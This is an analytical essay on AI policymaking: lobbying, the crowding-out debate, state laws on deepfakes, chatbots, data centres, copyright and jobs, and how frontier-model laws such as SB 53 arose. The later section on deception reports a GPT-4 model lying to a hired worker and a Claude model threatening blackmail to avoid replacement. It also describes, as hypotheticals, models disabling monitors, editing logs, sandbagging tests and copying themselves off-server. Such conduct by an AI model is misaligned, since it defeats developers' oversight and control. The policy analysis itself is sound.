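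A super PAC can influence AI policy without changing anyone's mind about AI. It could pay for advertisements that praise a candidate's record on taxes or attack her views on immigration, and never mention AI. The candidate and other politicians would know who had paid and why, even if voters didn't. A state legislator thinking of copying Bores's bill now knows that it could bring millions of dollars in attacks, but also millions in support.

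Campaign spending doesn't guarantee a politician's support, however. Leading the Future spent over $2 million supporting Byron Donalds for governor of Florida, and he then backed state AI rules that its donors opposed. Protests can also affect donors. Brockman dropped a planned second donation of $25 million after OpenAI's staff protested over the Bores race. Alex Jacquez of Groundwork Collective, a progressive advocacy group, told reporters that members of Congress would fear angry voters more than the industry's money.

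He may be right about a vote that gets wide news coverage. Most decisions about AI get less attention, such as whether a committee schedules a hearing or how a bill defines a frontier model. Voters who rank AI well below inflation are unlikely to follow these decisions, but a group that exists to influence AI policy will. It is also easier to block a bill than to pass one, because a bill must pass both houses and usually needs 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate, which means 41 senators can stop it. So Leading the Future could lose many of the races it cares about and still get much of what it wants.

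The elections also sent experts to Congress. Public First supported Scott Wiener and Manny Rutinel, who had written major AI laws in California and Colorado, and both won seats in the House. They already know that frontier models might be dangerous, so they don't depend on voters, journalists or lobbyists to tell them.

### Whether one risk crowds out another

Many critics argue that talk of human extinction draws attention away from the harm AI does now. *Big bang, low bar* describes a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". On this view, time spent on a hypothetical catastrophe leaves officials less time for people who have already lost jobs or been wrongly arrested.

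People who fear loss of control could make the opposite complaint, that a legislature could spend every session on deepfakes and chatbots without getting to frontier models. Some state legislatures do have little time, meeting for only about a month a year, according to Schiff and Schiff. In 2023, state legislators introduced 191 AI bills and passed 14, according to Hatz and colleagues.

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the critics' claim that warnings about extinction make people worry less about bias, misinformation and job losses. They ran three preregistered experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 members of the public, 1,500 of them British and the rest American. Some participants read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read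 about harms AI already causes or about its benefits, and a comparison group read nothing. The researchers took the headlines from real articles and used ChatGPT to rewrite them in the style of the *New York Times* so that they differed only in content. Everyone then rated various risks.

The headlines made people take extinction more seriously. Ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe rose by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. But concern about present harms did not consistently fall. In the first experiment, people who had read about extinction rated AI 0.18 points more capable of causing present harms. In the second, their ratings of how much those harms would matter if they happened were 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. That drop is the best evidence for the critics, but it narrowly missed statistical significance after Hoes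 and Gilardi corrected for the number of hypotheses they tested. It did not reappear in the third and largest experiment, where the difference was 0.11 points in the other direction and could easily have been chance.

In every group in the third experiment, people also considered present harms more likely than existential ones. The blog post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* cites the study to argue that one worry about AI usually adds to others instead of replacing them. That seems a fair reading for individuals, at least in the short term. But five headlines can't reproduce years of news coverage, and a newspaper that runs a story about extinction may drop one about a wrongful arrest to make room. The experiments didn't test the effect of such choices, because the researchers decided what everyone read.

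We can infer even less about legislatures from these results. A person can rate two risks nine out of ten each, but a committee chair with one free hearing before the summer has to pick one subject. If she picks deepfakes, a hearing on loss of control has to wait until the autumn, even if every voter in her district is equally worried about both. Drafting staff and debate time are limited too. So citizens' concern about present harms could hold steady while a legislature stopped working on them, or the reverse.

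But legislative attention is not completely fixed. A hearing on chatbots may teach members enough about AI to take on a harder subject the next year, and one bill can cover several risks. To find out which effect is stronger, researchers would have to track hearings and bills over time and check whether those on present harms became rarer when officials talked more about extinction.

The state committees' reports partly test the claim that warnings about extinction distract lawmakers from present harms. Nearly all of the 18 reports came out after May 2023, when leading AI scientists and company heads publicly compared the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. If that warning had taken over official discussion, it should have shown up in these reports, but none mentioned AI pursuing its own goals, and most mentioned discrimination. This is strong evidence that the warning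 didn't distract these committees, though it doesn't rule out distraction in Congress or in national governments that held summits on catastrophic risk. It is much weaker evidence for the opposite claim, that concern about present harms distracts lawmakers from catastrophic risks. The committees may have spent time on discrimination that they would otherwise have spent on loss of control, or nobody may have raised loss of control.

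The reports also suggest that both complaints overlook how much attention lawmakers give to AI's benefits. Committees gave more space to what AI could do for their state's hospitals, farms and offices than to any of its dangers. An official who wants her state to attract AI companies has a reason to keep the discussion of every risk short, so campaigners who argue over which risk deserves her attention may be competing for a small part of her time.

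Crowding out can also start with campaigners' choice of message. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that warnings about extinction have not produced lasting public pressure, partly because people avoid thinking about death and can't connect the warning to their own lives. They tested messages on 1,063 people and found that concern rises when messages deal with jobs, relationships and mental health. Several of them work for advocacy organisations, so they have a practical interest in what works. If campaigners who mainly fear loss of control follow this advice, they may get more people to write to their representatives. But people who write after seeing an advertisement about chatbots and teenagers will ask for rules on that, and a senator who agrees may do nothing about whether developers can control their models.

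## Which AI risks have become law: deepfakes, chatbots, data centres, copyright and jobs compared

Between January and 1 July 2026, American states enacted 109 laws on AI and 28 on data centres, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI models. Brennen (2026), in *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*, found that 14 of the 109 AI laws (13%) dealt with companion chatbots, which simulate a friend or partner. Data-centre laws made up a fifth of the combined 137. Only Illinois was about to enact a law on the safety of frontier models, which would add less than 1% to that total.

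In 2025, California and New York each passed a law on companion chatbots and another on frontier models, so legislators elsewhere could copy either kind. In the first half of 2026, 14 states passed chatbot laws. Republicans fully controlled eight of those states and Democrats six. Only Illinois passed a frontier-model law, though Connecticut copied one small part, protection for employees who report dangers. A lack of laws to copy therefore can't explain why frontier-model laws spread so much less than chatbot laws.

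Part of the reason may be President Trump's December 2025 order against burdensome state AI laws, which exempted laws on child safety and data-centre infrastructure. Brennen thinks both subjects would have drawn plenty of attention anyway.

### Why the totals differ

Trackers' totals for AI laws in 2025 vary widely. Brennen counts 159, MultiState's *2025 State of State AI Policy* counts 144 from 1,208 bills, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI* (2025) counts 20 from 210 bills.

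Most of the gap comes from definitions. MultiState, a firm that tracks legislation for its clients, includes bills on self-driving cars, facial recognition and committees to study AI. The Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, counts only measures likely to bind companies that build or use AI, and it leaves out changes to criminal law. This excludes many of the laws on deepfakes, the largest single subject in MultiState's *2025 Enacted AI Laws* (2025), which accounted for 65 (48%) of the 136 laws it had found by that November. Deepfakes therefore appear to be the main subject of state AI laws in MultiState's list, while healthcare and chatbots are more prominent in the Future of Privacy Forum's.

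Politicians can also choose between counting bills and counting laws. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, cited 1,200 state bills as evidence that the states were going in fifty different directions. The Institute for Family Studies (2026) replied that only 136 of 1,136 bills had become law in 2025, and that only 26 of those (about 2% of all the bills) directly regulated AI companies. These figures slightly understate the share of bills that become law, because MultiState counts each pair of New York bills as two when introduced but one when passed.

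A count of laws also doesn't measure how much each one does. Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026), a survey by a group that lobbies for start-ups, describes two Tennessee laws from the same session. One makes it a serious felony to knowingly train AI to do things such as provide emotional support, and the other orders a study of how to regulate chatbots. Each counts as one law, as does Colorado's SB 189, which replaced the state's broad 2024 law on high-risk AI with weaker rules on notice and disclosure before the older law took effect.

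The July figures leave out California, whose legislature passed dozens of bills on AI and privacy on 31 August, the last day of its session. On 10 September, Governor Gavin Newsom signed 13 bills on children and technology, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom signed 13 new laws to protect kids from technology* (2026). One places a four-year ban on the sale of toys with built-in chatbots. Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* (2026) describes two more new laws that set up a system for auditing AI, and three bills that Newsom vetoed, saying mainly that they were too broad or too hard to carry out.

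### Deepfakes

Laws on sexual deepfakes came quickly, and almost nobody defends the people who make these images. In October 2023, a classmate of Elliston Berry, a 14-year-old in Texas, used an app to make fake nude images from ordinary photographs of her and shared them. She and her mother took the case to Senator Ted Cruz, who introduced the TAKE IT DOWN Act in June 2024. The House of Representatives passed it by 409 votes to 2, and President Trump signed it in May 2025, nineteen months after the images appeared.

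The Act makes it a crime to publish sexual images of a real person without their consent, whether a camera or an AI system made them. Since May 2026, platforms have also had to take such images down within 48 hours. Both remedies had precedents. Prosecutors had already charged people over stolen intimate photographs, and platforms already removed pirated films when the owners complained. Free-speech groups did not defend the deepfakes, but they warned that the deadline would push platforms into deleting lawful pictures. Meta and Snap, which would have to remove the images, supported the Act.

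Most state laws on deepfakes also target the person who makes or spreads the image, but a few cover companies. Texas gives apps and websites 72 hours to remove a sexual deepfake after a reasonable request, and a 2025 California law makes firms liable if they knowingly help a deepfake pornography service keep running. Engine expects later bills to cover hosting companies, payment firms and the makers of AI image tools. If they do, opposition will probably grow, because those companies have lawful customers to consider.

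Britain and the European Union faced a much larger case in January 2026. Users of the social network X were asking its built-in chatbot, Grok, to undress women, and sometimes children, in photographs. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened a formal investigation into X on 12 January, and the European Commission opened its own on 26 January. X restricted the feature in the meantime.

Officials could act within weeks because legislators had already given them the powers. Ofcom used the Online Safety Act of 2023 and the Commission used the Digital Services Act of 2022, both of which make large platforms assess and reduce the risk of illegal material. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 had also made it an offence to create a sexual deepfake of an adult without consent, but this had no effect for months, until the scandal prompted ministers to bring the offence into force in February.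 Ministers also promised to ban tools designed for making such pictures. These cases fit Kingdon's idea that solutions have to exist before a problem gets attention.

### Chatbots and the parents who testified

Chatbots have more respectable defenders, since many people happily use them for homework or company, and the victims' families had to overcome that support. In October 2024, Megan Garcia, a mother in Florida, sued Character.AI after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died in April 2025. He had started using ChatGPT for help with his maths homework, and his parents' lawsuit alleges that it later coached him towards suicide. Garcia and Adam's father, Matthew Raine, both testified to a Senate subcommittee in September 2025.

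A month later, Newsom signed California's first chatbot law and vetoed a stricter bill within hours. AP's *California governor vetoes bill to restrict kids' access to AI chatbots* (2025) reports that the law requires chatbots to remind users that they are not talking to a human, every three hours for minors, and requires companies to adopt a procedure for users who talk about suicide. The vetoed bill would have barred companies from offering companion chatbots to under-18s unless they could ensure that the chatbots would not encourage self-harm or have sexual conversations. Newsom said this might amount to a total ban for minors.

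Technology companies and their associations had spent at least $2.5 million on lobbying against such measures in the first six months of the session, according to a campaign group that AP quotes. The Los Angeles Times' *California backs down on AI laws so more tech leaders don't flee* (2025) describes companies' threats to leave the state and advertisements warning that students would fall behind in school. Even the law that Newsom signed had become weaker before it passed. Mithani (2025), in *What Tech Bills California Governor Newsom Signed Or Vetoed in 2025*, reports that Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, had withdrawn its support for it and backed the stricter bill. Public alarm and the testimony of bereaved parents were therefore enough to get only a modest law in the autumn of 2025.

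Common Sense Media then tried to bypass the governor with a ballot measure, and in December OpenAI proposed a milder rival. The two merged their proposals in January 2026 (Jefferson Public Radio, *OpenAI, childrens' advocates join forces on California initiative to protect kids*, 2026). The joint measure would have made companies estimate users' ages, submit to independent audits, stop advertising to children and prevent chatbots from simulating romance with them. It dropped Common Sense Media's plan to keep minors away from any chatbot capable of sexual talk. EPIC (2026), a privacy group, joined a coalition that asked OpenAI to withdraw the measure, partly because it would limit families' ability to sue.

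Californians never voted on the measure. KESQ's *What's on California's November ballot?* (2026) lists all 14 statewide measures, and none is about AI. But the threat of a vote may have helped persuade the legislature to act. A critic told LAist that the measure would be useful for bargaining with lawmakers. Common Sense Media's founder, James Steyer, said in January that ideally lawmakers would quickly pass something similar themselves, according to Axios' *OpenAI and kids' safety advocates team up on California ballot measure* (2026). Eight months later, Newsom signed Adam's Law, which contains many of the same ideas.

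Adam's Law applies mainly to companies that let children use companion chatbots. National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements* (2026) explains that these companies must assess the risks before they release a new or substantially changed chatbot, and plan how it will respond if a child is in crisis. Children get no more than one hour at a time and two hours a day unless a parent changes the settings. The law also requires independent audits and lets children who are harmed, or their parents, sue.

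Adam's Law is demanding, but it requires reasonable precautions, which a company can take and an auditor can check. The earlier, vetoed bill would have required companies to show that a chatbot was not foreseeably capable of encouraging a child to self-harm, which is hard to promise because nobody writes the chatbot's answers.

OpenAI also changed its position. A year earlier it had argued that state laws would create confusion and cost too much to follow, but Forlini (2026), in *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift*, reports that it negotiated over the text, sometimes heatedly, and then supported the bill. OpenAI said Anthropic, Google, Meta and Amazon were equally involved. Anthropic reportedly negotiated an exemption because it doesn't allow users under 18. However, no company that offers a companion chatbot can be fully exempt, because it must still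 check users' ages or give everyone the protections meant for children.

Companies may support a strict law and still try to limit which products it covers. McQue (2026) reports in *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* that technology companies are trying to write chatbot rules that exempt some of their key products. O'Leary (2026), an OpenAI executive, wrote in *As the AI age evolves, Colorado must step up* that a Colorado chatbot bill did not go far enough, and proposed audits and stronger enforcement. OpenAI may sincerely want these protections, but it also has an interest in rules that resemble its existing practices, such as predicting users' ages, and that its competitors would have to follow.

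Lawmakers also had personal reasons to act. Several took their own children out of school to attend the signing, where Adam's mother, Maria, also spoke. Buffy Wicks, one of the legislators behind the package, said that many lawmakers were struggling with technology's effect on their own children, and described a "fever pitch from parents" demanding action. Legislators in that position can know what voters fear without a poll, and can understand what happened to the Raines without knowing how a language model works.

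People who agree about the problem may still disagree about the details. Brennen found Republicans more likely than Democrats to want strong age checks and parental oversight. In Congress, a bill to keep under-18s off AI companions cleared the Senate Judiciary Committee unanimously in April 2026, according to Orrick's *AI Law Center* (2026). But when Newsom signed Adam's Law in September, he still complained that Congress had failed to act. Passing a law may not be enough. Ed Howard, a lawyer at the Children's Advocacy Institute, told reporters that companies were still challenging some of the best existing laws in court and that officials had not yet enforced many others.

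### Data centres

For about 15 years, state legislators did little about data centres except give them tax breaks. That began to change in 2025. Brennen's figure of 28 new laws by July 2026 is close to the 27 a year earlier, but many of the newer laws restrict the industry instead of subsidising it. Oklahoma requires electricity companies to charge very large users for the costs they cause. Idaho limits where data centres can buy water for cooling, and Washington and Maine have cut back tax breaks.

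People can object to a data centre without knowing what AI is. A pensioner whose electricity bill goes up has the same complaint whether she thinks of a chatbot as a database or as an employee, and she can take it to a state commission that has regulated electricity prices for decades. Data centres account for a fifth of the new laws, which would be surprising if people's mental models of AI determined which of its effects governments acted on.

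States have been more cautious about stopping data centre construction. Dozens of cities have paused it, but Maine's governor vetoed a statewide moratorium, and in July New York's governor had yet to decide on another. Industry pressure can also weaken milder bills. In 2025, a California bill to protect other customers from higher electricity rates became a law ordering a study, after what Mithani calls aggressive lobbying by the Data Center Coalition and other technology groups.

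### Copyright in America and Britain

The victims of copying are just as easy to identify, and some are famous, but they have won few new laws. In the United States, much of the dispute went to court because the main question was whether existing law already forbade the copying. This gives legislators an easy reason to wait while judges decide. In June 2025, two federal judges in California ruled that Anthropic's and Meta's training on books was fair use, an exception to copyright. The judge in Meta's case added that such training would often be illegal and that the plaintiffs had made the wrong arguments. Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a related claim about pirated copies of books.

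State legislators have mostly asked for disclosure. Since January 2026, California has required developers to publish a general description of their training data, and a federal court declined to block the law when a developer challenged it. A tougher bill, AB 412, would make developers keep a database of all the copyrighted works they use, but it stalled in July 2025. Mullin (2025) welcomed the delay in *California A.B. 412 Stalls Out*, writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that thought the bill threatened small developers. Engine, which still opposed the bill in mid-2026, argues that start-ups would have neither the money nor the technical ability to comply.

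Artists seem to do better when they complain about fake versions of themselves than about AI training on their work. In 2026, Washington gave people a property right in forged digital likenesses of them. A singer can use such a law against someone who imitates her voice, but not against a company that trained a model on her songs.

In Britain, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 dealt with both deepfakes and copyright. While Parliament was debating the bill, ministers were consulting on a separate plan to let developers train on copyrighted work unless the owner opted out. Elton John and Paul McCartney were among the musicians who objected. Beeban Kidron, a film director who sits in the House of Lords, proposed making developers disclose which works they had used. The Lords voted for versions of this several times, and each time the government used its Commons majority to remove it. The Act,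 passed in June 2025, made creating sexual deepfakes an offence, but on copyright it only required ministers to publish reports.

The two decisions seem to have differed because of whom each would burden. The deepfake offence burdened people whom no minister wanted to protect, while a duty to disclose training data would have fallen on companies that the government hoped would invest in Britain. General beliefs about AI can't easily explain the difference, because the same legislators made both decisions in the same months. Public sympathy can't explain it either, because the musicians had plenty.

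The campaign did block the opt-out plan. Only 3% of consultation respondents supported it, and in March 2026 ministers said it was no longer their preferred option. They did not replace it with a new copyright law.

The dispute may also have delayed British legislation on frontier models. Before the 2024 election, the Labour Party promised binding rules for the few companies developing the most powerful models. In June 2025, the Guardian reported that ministers planned a larger AI bill that would also cover copyright, and that it was at least a year away. Because one bill would cover both issues, the rules on frontier models had to wait until the copyright dispute was settled.

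But the copyright dispute probably prolonged the delay rather than starting it. The Guardian had reported in February 2025, before the fight in the Lords peaked, that ministers were holding the bill back to stay close to the new Trump administration. The dispute is still one of the better examples of a present harm crowding out work on loss of control. This happened because the government's programme had limited room, which would have had the same effect however much the public worried about either risk.

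### Jobs

Public concern about an AI risk does not always lead to laws. Job losses are one of the public's most common worries about AI, yet none of the 26 laws that MultiState found placing duties on private companies in 2025 stops an employer from replacing people with AI or makes it pay more to do so.

Some laws cover AI at work, and the law firm Epstein Becker Green (2026) treats employment as one of the three fields in its tracker of state AI laws. The main disputes have been about how employers use software to judge workers. On 30 September 2026, Newsom signed California's No Robo Bosses Act, which forbids employers to rely solely on an automated system when they discipline or dismiss someone. The state's labour federation sponsored the bill, and the state's chamber of commerce led the opposition, arguing that the bill's definitions were too vague to comply with. Newsom had vetoed a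 similar bill a year earlier.

This law would help a warehouse worker whom a computer programme dismissed for being slow, but not a translator whose manager decided, after careful thought, that a chatbot was cheaper. The law would allow the manager's decision because a person made it.

A few laws protect particular jobs, usually as a way of protecting someone else. Illinois allows only licensed professionals to offer therapy. Nevada bars schools from using AI for the core mental health work of counsellors and psychologists. Texas and Maryland stop health insurers from letting software alone refuse treatment, so someone must be paid to review those decisions. Legislators can defend these rules as patient safety or child welfare, and licensing boards already enforce similar ones. Such rules are harder to defend for translators and junior programmers, who usually need no licence and whose customers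 are rarely in danger.

Many of the local officials whom Hatz and colleagues surveyed expected job losses, so ignorance does not explain the shortfall. One difficulty is proving that AI caused a particular loss. Suppose a bank dismisses 300 people in a year when it also buys an AI system and closes a branch, and interest rates fall. None of the 300 can show that AI was the reason. New York now asks employers who announce mass layoffs whether automation contributed, but it relies on the employers' own answers.

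Writing a law to prevent job losses is harder still. Replacing workers with machines is legal, unlike most of what deepfake laws forbid, which was already close to a crime, and governments have often encouraged it because it makes goods cheaper. A law against it would have to define which machines count, and every employer in the state would have a reason to oppose it, not only AI companies. Many state committees on AI were also explicitly meant to help their state's economy benefit from it, so they were unlikely to recommend such a law.

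The counts may also miss some of what governments do about job losses. Governments usually help people who lose their jobs through unemployment benefit and retraining, and a bill to fund either might never mention AI. The Future of Privacy Forum deliberately leaves out state investment in workforce development. A fuller count would make governments look somewhat more responsive to fear about jobs, although these programmes only help people after they lose their work and do nothing to make employers keep workers.

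The problem affects discrimination as well as jobs. Many people also worry about biased AI, and it has identifiable victims, such as Robert Williams, who was wrongly arrested. But Brennen describes a near-total collapse in 2026 of broad laws against algorithmic discrimination. Colorado's original law would have put duties on companies in many industries. It faced a federal lawsuit that the Justice Department joined, and the legislature replaced it. In the same session, the legislature passed a much narrower law to stop health insurers from denying coverage solely because of AI-generated data about groups of people.

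### What predicts a law besides concern

Identifiable victims plainly help to get laws passed. Elliston Berry and the Raine family gave legislators someone to act for, and families' stories explain much of why chatbot laws spread so far ahead of frontier laws. But victims aren't always enough, as the cases of musicians and wrongly arrested men show. Adding child protection to a bill isn't always enough either. *Five AI trends in the 2026 US state legislative session* (Botero and Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) describes frontier bills in Nebraska, Tennessee and Utah that also required child protection plans, and none of those states had enacted a frontier law by July.

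The scope of a measure is a better guide to whether it passed than the level of public concern. On many subjects, a narrow measure passed where a broad one failed. Newsom vetoed a near-ban on chatbots for minors and later signed a law requiring precautions. States made data centres pay more for electricity, but Maine's governor vetoed a pause on building them. California required a summary of training data, but a bill requiring a complete database stalled. Several states forbid insurers to leave refusals to a machine, but no state has kept a broad law against algorithmic discrimination in its original form.

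Narrow measures have fewer opponents, and those opponents can usually accept them. This probably explains the timing of Adam's Law better than any change in how much Californians worried, because they were already alarmed in 2025. In Baumgartner and Jones's terms, companies could offer a respectable image of chatbots as tutors and companions, and the law left most of that image intact. The theory explains data centres less well. That industry can also promise jobs and growth, but it lost some of its privileges within two years, perhaps because the people who pay for its electricity are also voters.

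The evidence for this pattern covers only a handful of subjects and comes mostly from one country. It is also easy to call a bill narrow after it has passed, and bills often become narrow because their opponents have already won concessions. In that case, how much a bill demands partly reflects how strong its opponents were. Public concern may still matter at the start, since a legislature is unlikely to bargain over a problem that nobody has complained about.

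Frontier model legislation fits the pattern in one respect, because Newsom vetoed a demanding safety bill in 2024 and signed a more limited one in 2025. But grieving families and angry electricity customers were not asking for either bill.

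## How loss of control and deception entered law through experts

Since January 2026, California has required developers to report to the state's emergency services office when one of their models deceives them in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. New York and Illinois have passed laws with an identically worded rule. When Illinois legislators voted on theirs in May 2026, few American voters ranked AI among their top issues, and probably even fewer were thinking about deceptive models.

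### A veto and a panel of experts

California's first attempt to regulate frontier models was SB 1047, a 2024 bill by state senator Scott Wiener. The bill would have required developers to be able to shut a dangerous model down completely, hire outside auditors, and hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A new state board would have overseen the developers. If a model killed someone, its developer could have been fined up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train it.

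Some of the warnings behind SB 1047 came from AI developers' own staff. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted the open letter in which OpenAI employees complained of companies' "weak obligations" to share what they know about AI's risks. The committee said the bill would strengthen those obligations. But OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, and Anthropic gave it only qualified approval after amendments.

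Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. In his veto message, which the same committee's *SB 53* (2025) reproduces, he objected that the bill covered only the largest models, though smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it did not account for how a model was used. He also wanted more evidence about where the technology was heading. But he agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

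He then appointed a working group led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. Its June 2025 report compared developers to tobacco companies, which knew that smoking causes lung cancer and hid it. It also warned that sufficiently capable AI systems might learn to deceive people to get around oversight. The group recommended that developers publish their safety practices and report serious incidents, and that the law protect whistleblowers.

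Wiener put many of these recommendations into a new bill, SB 53. The advocacy groups Encode Justice, the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action sponsored it. Anthropic was the only leading frontier developer on the committee's list of supporters. In its letter, the company wrote that the bill would formalise practices that it and many competitors already followed, and that without a law, competition might push companies to cut back on them. The Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group opposed the bill outright, while the state's chamber of commerce and two technology associations opposed it unless legislators made further changes. LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) records a final Senate vote of 29 to 8.

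The committee had no victims of loss of control to cite, so it relied on tests. In one, GPT-4 claimed to be a person with poor eyesight so that a worker it had hired online would solve a puzzle meant to keep bots out. In another, a Claude model about to be replaced indicated that it would blackmail the engineer in charge. Both examples come from developers' system cards. The committee acknowledged that these behaviours appeared in research settings and that experts disagree about how much they matter. Birkland's work on focusing events suggests that such results seldom change the wider policy agenda, but they were enough for a committee whose staff had read the documents.

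### What California's law counts as deception

SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. Most of its duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish a safety framework for catastrophic risks and follow it. A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model helping to make a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

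The law also lists four kinds of "critical safety incident" that developers must report. One occurs when a model "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer to subvert the controls or monitoring" (full text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The deception must show a materially increased catastrophic risk and happen outside "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior".

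For example, testers might tell a model that they are about to replace it, then give it an easy way to turn off its monitor and lie about having done so. If the model does both, the developer doesn't have to report it. This exception makes sense because otherwise the companies that searched hardest for deception would have the most to report. But if the same model edits a log during ordinary work to hide its actions from its monitor, the developer may have to tell the state.

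The law is less clear about a model that hides an ability. Suppose a model gives wrong answers when testers check whether it can help make a dangerous virus. The testers designed the questions to measure its knowledge, not to provoke deception, so the exception doesn't seem to apply. The developer could argue that a wrong answer doesn't subvert any control. A regulator could reply that it does if the developer uses the test to decide which safeguards the model needs.

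There are two larger gaps. The law covers a model deceiving its developer, so it might not cover a model misleading an outside tester such as AISI. A developer can also report only the deception it notices. If models become harder to monitor, as AISI expects, the state could receive fewer reports while the problem gets worse.

The reporting rules cover loss of control more narrowly than deception. A developer has to report an incident as loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury, and the same condition applies when someone steals a model's weights. If an agent copied itself to a rented server and kept working there after engineers ended its job, the developer would not have to report a loss of control unless someone was hurt. Late amendments limited some types of incident to those that cause actual harm, and deception is the only one of the four types that developers must report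 before anyone suffers harm.

### How the wording spread

New York's legislature passed a stricter bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. Alex Bores wrote it, and Andrew Gounardes led it in the state senate. Its text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), would have banned large developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Developers would also have had to report a model that acted without a user's request, or whose weights escaped, if this showed an increased risk of critical harm, a rule that could have covered the agent on the rented server even if it injured no one.

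Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December only after legislators agreed to change it. She complained that the original version would "impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Andrews reports in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* that the changes followed pressure from the technology industry. The final version, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, repeals the first one and mostly follows California's law. It adds California's clause on deception, but drops the ban on deployment and limits reports of loss of control to cases of death or injury.

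In Illinois, Senator Mary Edly-Allen sponsored SB 315, which OpenAI and Anthropic supported. Trade groups opposed it (da Costa, *America's Toughest AI Safety Law Just Passed in Illinois*). The state senate passed it 52 to 5 (CNHI, *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances*), and the governor signed it on 6 July (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026). Ten days later, Hugging Face disclosed that agents had broken into its systems. All three state laws were therefore in place before loss of control became front-page news.

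The three laws now differ mainly in how they find out about problems and punish violations.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audits | None | None | Every year from 2028 |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes | None | Yes |
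| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

The audits are the biggest addition. Under the version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* that the state senate passed, the auditor can have no financial interest in the developer, and the developer can't make payment depend on the result. Auditors may see unredacted documents, and the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law's requirements, including the developer's own framework, but doesn't have to decide whether the model is safe.

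The European Union took a different legal route to similar rules. Its AI Act imposes binding duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which by default means models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. Independent experts consulted companies, academics and campaigners, then drafted a code of practice that explains how to meet those duties. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who has long warned about losing control of AI, helped lead work on the safety chapter. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code in 2025. Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

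Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign has to show in another way that it complies with the Act. In *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) explain that the code singles out four risks: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks. Companies have to define tiers of risk by what a model can do, including at least one tier no current model has reached, and estimate when they might pass it. They have two days to report an incident that seriously disrupts critical infrastructure and five to report a serious cybersecurity breach. The code also calls for testing methods that reduce the risk of a model deceiving its evaluators, so it covers hidden abilities more directly than the state laws do.

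Chinese experts have taken up loss of control too. Zhang and colleagues report that a national standards committee added preventing it as a principle in its guidance in September 2025. Unlike the laws in the other examples, this guidance isn't binding. But public demand is unlikely to explain the addition, because Lundgren and Tallberg's Chinese respondents showed no clear preference for safety.

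### Quiet politics

In *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), the political scientist Pepper Culpepper studied how France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan dealt with corporate takeovers. Few voters take an interest in takeover rules, so politicians have little to gain from mastering them and tend to defer to people who already know the subject, mostly company managers. These managers lobby, sit on the working groups that draft rules, and explain the issue to journalists. Culpepper argued that managers usually get their way while an issue stays quiet, but lose much of this advantage once voters begin to watch.

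The Illinois law fits this description well. *Behind the scenes of Illinois' AI regulatory negotiations* (Moore, 2026) describes months of hearings and closed-door talks, which OpenAI and Anthropic joined through lobbyists they had hired in the state capital. Edly-Allen had first sponsored a bill that also required child protection plans for chatbots. She switched to SB 315 after what she called "recommendations and red lines" emerged from the talks. Companies wanted Illinois to match California and New York so that they wouldn't face a different law in every state. *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances* (Schweikert, 2026) reports that lawmakers were seeking a "de facto" national standard at the urging of industry lobbyists.

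California's law fits less exactly because business was divided. Anthropic supported SB 53, while the main trade associations opposed it, and the companies that wanted no law lost. The bill's other supporters included AI safety groups, trade unions, and organisations that mostly work on children's safety, such as Common Sense Media and Mothers Against Media Addiction. Support from a frontier developer may have helped Wiener, because without it legislators would have had to judge for themselves whether the rules were workable.

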